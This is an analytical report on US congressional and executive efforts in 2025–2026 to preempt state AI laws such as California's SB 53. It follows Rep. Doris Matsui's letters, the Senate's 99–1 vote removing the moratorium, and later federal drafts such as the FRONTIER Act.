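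In May 2025, The Markup counted 30 California bills at risk from the ban, in addition to existing laws. The best known of the state's later AI laws is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

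The laws in Matsui's June letter mostly protect people in particular situations, such as patients and job applicants. SB 53 addresses dangers that the most powerful AI models could pose to the public at large. It applies only to AI and relies on civil penalties, so the moratorium would have blocked its enforcement. General consumer law would have replaced little of it. A state can sue a company for false safety claims, but only a law like SB 53 requires the company to publish its safety plans or report an accident.

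In her November 2025 letter, Matsui called California's SB 53 "a common-sense framework" and wrote that leading AI companies agreed with its direction. Anthropic had endorsed it, and Meta had called it a positive step. OpenAI said that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". OpenAI was praising a state law that could fit into a national standard, and a company could do that while wanting Congress to override the states.

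## Why did the Senate remove the provision, and did the dispute end there?

House Republicans needed to tie the moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to the budget. Otherwise, Democratic senators could have used the Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budget matters out of reconciliation bills, to strike it. Jay Obernolte made that link at the May markup by saying the moratorium would "safeguard" the bill's $500 million for federal computer systems, according to Inside Global Tech.

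Matsui and her California colleagues answered him in their June 5 letter, which Matsui's office published. They wrote that states already cannot restrict the federal government or impose obligations on it, and that this covers the rules agencies follow when buying technology. State AI laws therefore did not threaten the $500 million, and suspending them would not protect it. They concluded that the moratorium had no effect on the federal budget.

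Their legal premise is sound. A California rule on hiring software would not bind the Department of Commerce, but it would bind the companies that sell to the department, which the letter leaves out. A vendor that spends more on complying with state rules may charge federal customers more or release products later. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan had expected the committee to make roughly this argument.

A possible change in the price of some software probably would not have saved the House text. That effect is very small compared with the suspension of AI laws in every state, so it would very likely have counted as "merely incidental" under the Byrd Rule. The law firm Covington wrote on its blog, Inside Global Tech, in May that the Senate parliamentarian might take the same view. This would have been a safer argument for Matsui than claiming that the ban had no budget effect at all. Republicans held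 53 seats, so they would have needed seven Democrats to get around an adverse ruling.

### The ban becomes a condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee published its own version on the day Matsui sent her letter. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, explained in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that the new text kept the ten-year ban but made it a condition of receiving money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. The text also dropped the money for federal computer systems and added $500 million to BEAD. A state could have kept enforcing its AI laws only by turning down the BEAD money.

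This was a shrewd answer to the Byrd Rule. The House had put a ban next to some spending and claimed the two were connected. The Senate made the ban one of the conditions for receiving the money, which is much easier to defend as budget policy. Matsui's point about federal agencies no longer applied, because the money would now go to the states.

Matsui sent a second letter on June 12, co-led by fellow House Democrats April McClain Delaney, Greg Landsman and Troy Carter. Her office published the text in *Matsui, McClain Delaney, Landsman, Carter Urge Senate Leadership to Strike Provision* (2025). They called the condition "both coercive and irresponsible" because it made states choose between expanding internet access and protecting their residents. They also objected to the timing. The government had already committed all of BEAD's $42.45 billion, and states were close to starting construction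 when the Trump administration froze progress for nearly six months and then changed the rules. They wrote that the condition "plainly violates" the Byrd Rule but didn't explain why.

Whether the condition was coercive depended on how much money a state could lose, and the two sides disagreed about that. Matsui and her co-signers thought the condition would let the administration "claw back long-awarded funding". Cruz's office said only the new $500 million was at risk. Divided equally among the states, that would be $10 million each, which California could easily have given up. But California's share of the original fund was about $1.9 billion.

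The Supreme Court lets Congress attach conditions to federal grants unless they leave a state no real choice. In 1987 it upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of a typical state's budget, for refusing to expand the program. Even $1.9 billion is less than 1 percent of California's annual spending, so the amount alone would probably not have persuaded a court that the state had no real choice. Matsui's complaint about timing was stronger. In the Medicaid case the Court also objected that Congress had changed the program's terms after states joined, and taking back BEAD awards would have done something similar.

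### The rulings and the vote

Cantwell met the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, on June 18 and was still waiting for an answer that day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). On June 21 MacDonough advised that the broadband version could stay in the bill. Democrats reported a few days later that she had asked Cruz to rewrite it so that it did not apply to the $42.45 billion, and the final text tied the condition to the new $500 million. Matsui therefore lost her Byrd Rule argument against the version that came to a vote, although the rewrite partly addressed her complaint about money already awarded.

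Opponents now needed a majority to remove the provision. Democrats and allied independents had 47 votes, so they needed at least four Republicans.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had already appeared with Cantwell at a press briefing on June 18. "This is not the type of thing that we put into reconciliation bills," she told reporters. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, and Washington's Democratic attorney general joined them. Skrmetti said the ban would leave the country "at the mercy of the judgment of Big Tech" for ten years. Cantwell pointed out that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, also wanted the language removed. Greene had voted for H.R. 1 in the House and said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

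Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise on June 29 that shortened the ban from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. Exempted laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Tennessee could have argued that its ELVIS Act, which protects singers' voices, met this test. The exemptions did not cover California's AB 3030, on AI messages to patients, or New York City's audit requirement for hiring software.

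Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. She said the compromise could still let large technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives, and that Congress should pass its own protections before blocking the states' protections. She then offered an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate voted on it in the early hours of July 1, during the long series of amendment votes that precedes the final vote on a reconciliation bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the provision.

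### What decided the vote

Fewer senators opposed the idea than the 99–1 result suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove the provision he had written. Once Blackburn left the compromise, its supporters expected to lose, and they had little to gain from a recorded vote against protections for children. Republican leaders also had good reason not to prolong a fight within their own party, since the whole bill passed only 51–50 later that day, with the vice president breaking the tie.

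Blackburn's withdrawal is the best explanation for the timing. Cruz had designed the last version to win her over, and it collapsed within about a day of her withdrawing support. Other Republicans could not easily dismiss her objections as Democratic ones, because officials in their own party had been making them for weeks. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in May, and in late June 17 Republican governors asked Senate leaders to drop the ban. These officials had a direct interest, since they would have lost the power to enforce their states' laws. It is difficult to say how much Blackburn, the attorneys general and the governors each contributed, because senators gave few individual explanations and all but one voted the same way.

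No known evidence ties the result to Matsui's letters. She addressed them to four Senate leaders, two of them Democrats who already agreed with her. Her co-leaders on the June 12 letter were also Democrats, while the votes in doubt were Republican. Some of her arguments resemble Blackburn's, and the June 5 letter mentions both artists' voices and Tennessee, but Blackburn did not need Matsui to tell her about a law from her own state. In December 2025 Matsui's office wrote that she had "led opposition" to putting the moratorium in the bill, without crediting her with changing any senator's mind. That is a fair description of her role among House Democrats.

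### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again that autumn, seeking to add the ban to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense policy bill every year, which makes it a convenient vehicle for proposals that might not pass by themselves. The Byrd Rule does not apply to it, so Matsui could no longer object that the ban had nothing to do with the budget. In a letter of November 26, 2025, released by her office, she and more than 80 House colleagues instead complained that the ban's backers were trying to "quietly jam through" an idea the Senate had rejected.

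Matsui and her co-signers took the 99–1 vote as a "clear, bipartisan message" against freezing state safeguards. That reads too much into the vote, since Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it. They also cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults, including 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security. The survey is good evidence that people want rules, but it doesn't show whether they would rather have them from their state or from Congress, which is what the parties were arguing about.

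The November letter emphasizes harm from chatbots more than her June letters did. It mentions the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine and reports of psychosis linked to chatbots, and it says states have stepped in where the federal government has not. Its signers also offered to work on "robust federal legislation".

The defense bill passed without the ban. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Matsui had anticipated much of the order in her letter, based on press reports. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid to build its networks.

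"This is illegal federal coercion, plain and simple," Matsui said the same day in her office's *Matsui Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025). Her legal case was stronger than it had been in June, because Congress can put conditions on its own grants, within limits, while a president can add them only as far as the law behind a grant allows. Congress had twice declined to pass this condition. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), also wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

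But her claim that the order "would block states from responding" to AI risks goes too far. The order threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of money, but it did not suspend any state law. A state willing to accept those risks could keep enforcing its laws, as California has done.

Colorado is the best evidence that threats might be enough. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI act, which required companies to guard against discrimination by high-risk systems. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had wanted a pause on state AI laws a year earlier, so Colorado might have weakened the act anyway.

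On March 20, 2026, Don Beyer of Virginia introduced a bill to cancel the executive order, with Matsui among its 33 original cosponsors. The U.S. Congress' *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026) would give the order "no force or effect" and ban federal spending to carry it out. It would not stop Congress from passing a moratorium later, and the Justice Department could presumably still sue states under its ordinary powers. Republicans controlled the committees that received the bill, and Trump could have vetoed it, so it mainly served to put its sponsors' position on record. The same day Beyer introduced it, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" on AI.

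### The Great American AI Act

Democrats had easily agreed to oppose a ban that came with no federal rules, but they divided once Obernolte had a Democratic partner and a bill that included some federal rules. On June 4, 2026, he and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had signed Matsui's November letter, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Scott Peters, who had told the House committee he could accept a short pause, was one of the four other members who backed the draft's release, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

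The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, meaning a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that outside auditors would have checked the companies twice a year.

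Most of the protections in Matsui's June 2025 letter would probably have survived this draft. Rules on messages to patients, hiring software, mental health chatbots and digital replicas mainly concern the use of AI. The exception is AB 2013, California's law on training data, which Trahan's office listed among the laws the draft would override. Trahan's office also said the draft would "federalize" state safety laws for the most advanced models, such as California's SB 53. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal version, but for three years California could not have set stricter rules for how developers build those models.

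Trahan's support for the draft is consistent with her signature on the November letter. The letter objected to freezing state laws when there were no meaningful federal protections, and the draft offered some. Whether they were good enough was a matter of judgment. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, the most advanced models, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall as written. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, said the draft could block state rules on privacy and discrimination as well as safety. That worry is reasonable because a state law can arguably regulate both development and use, for example by requiring a developer to test a hiring model for bias before selling it.

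Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the current minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum. A House Democratic commission rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times. Ted Lieu, who had signed the November letter with Matsui, was less hostile. He praised Obernolte and Trahan for taking on a difficult subject but said a law limiting what states could do would need a very strong federal standard, according to his office.

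Matsui was not one of the draft's named backers, and there is no known statement of her view on it. Her earlier letters do not settle what she would think, because the draft addressed her complaint that the moratorium put nothing in place of state laws but would also have displaced SB 53, which she had praised.

### Preemption in December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed their proposal over the next seven weeks. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier models, outside audits of those risks, and reports of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. AB 2013 would probably survive because it requires a summary of training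 data, not a report on catastrophic risk. The office's summary also lists general laws, rules on the use of AI, protections for minors and state purchasing rules as safe from the bill, addressing several of Matsui's objections to the 2025 ban.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Its six sponsors are the same members who released the June draft, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Matsui is not among them.

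In the Senate, Cruz has been negotiating with the majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so it is unclear which state laws it would override. Cruz and Thune both voted to remove the moratorium in 2025, which is further reason not to treat that vote as a rejection of preemption itself.

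Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Meanwhile, the administration has tried other routes. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's original AI act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency had no such power. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether this theory or the Justice Department's task force would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

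Congress has therefore not overridden state AI laws, and any House bill that does not pass by early January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House, will lapse. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. California could then keep any part of SB 53 that went further than the federal act. But companies would still face different rules in different states, which Obernolte has been trying to prevent since 2025. Deciding which of two laws is more protective could also be difficult if, for example, one required faster incident reports and the other stricter audits.
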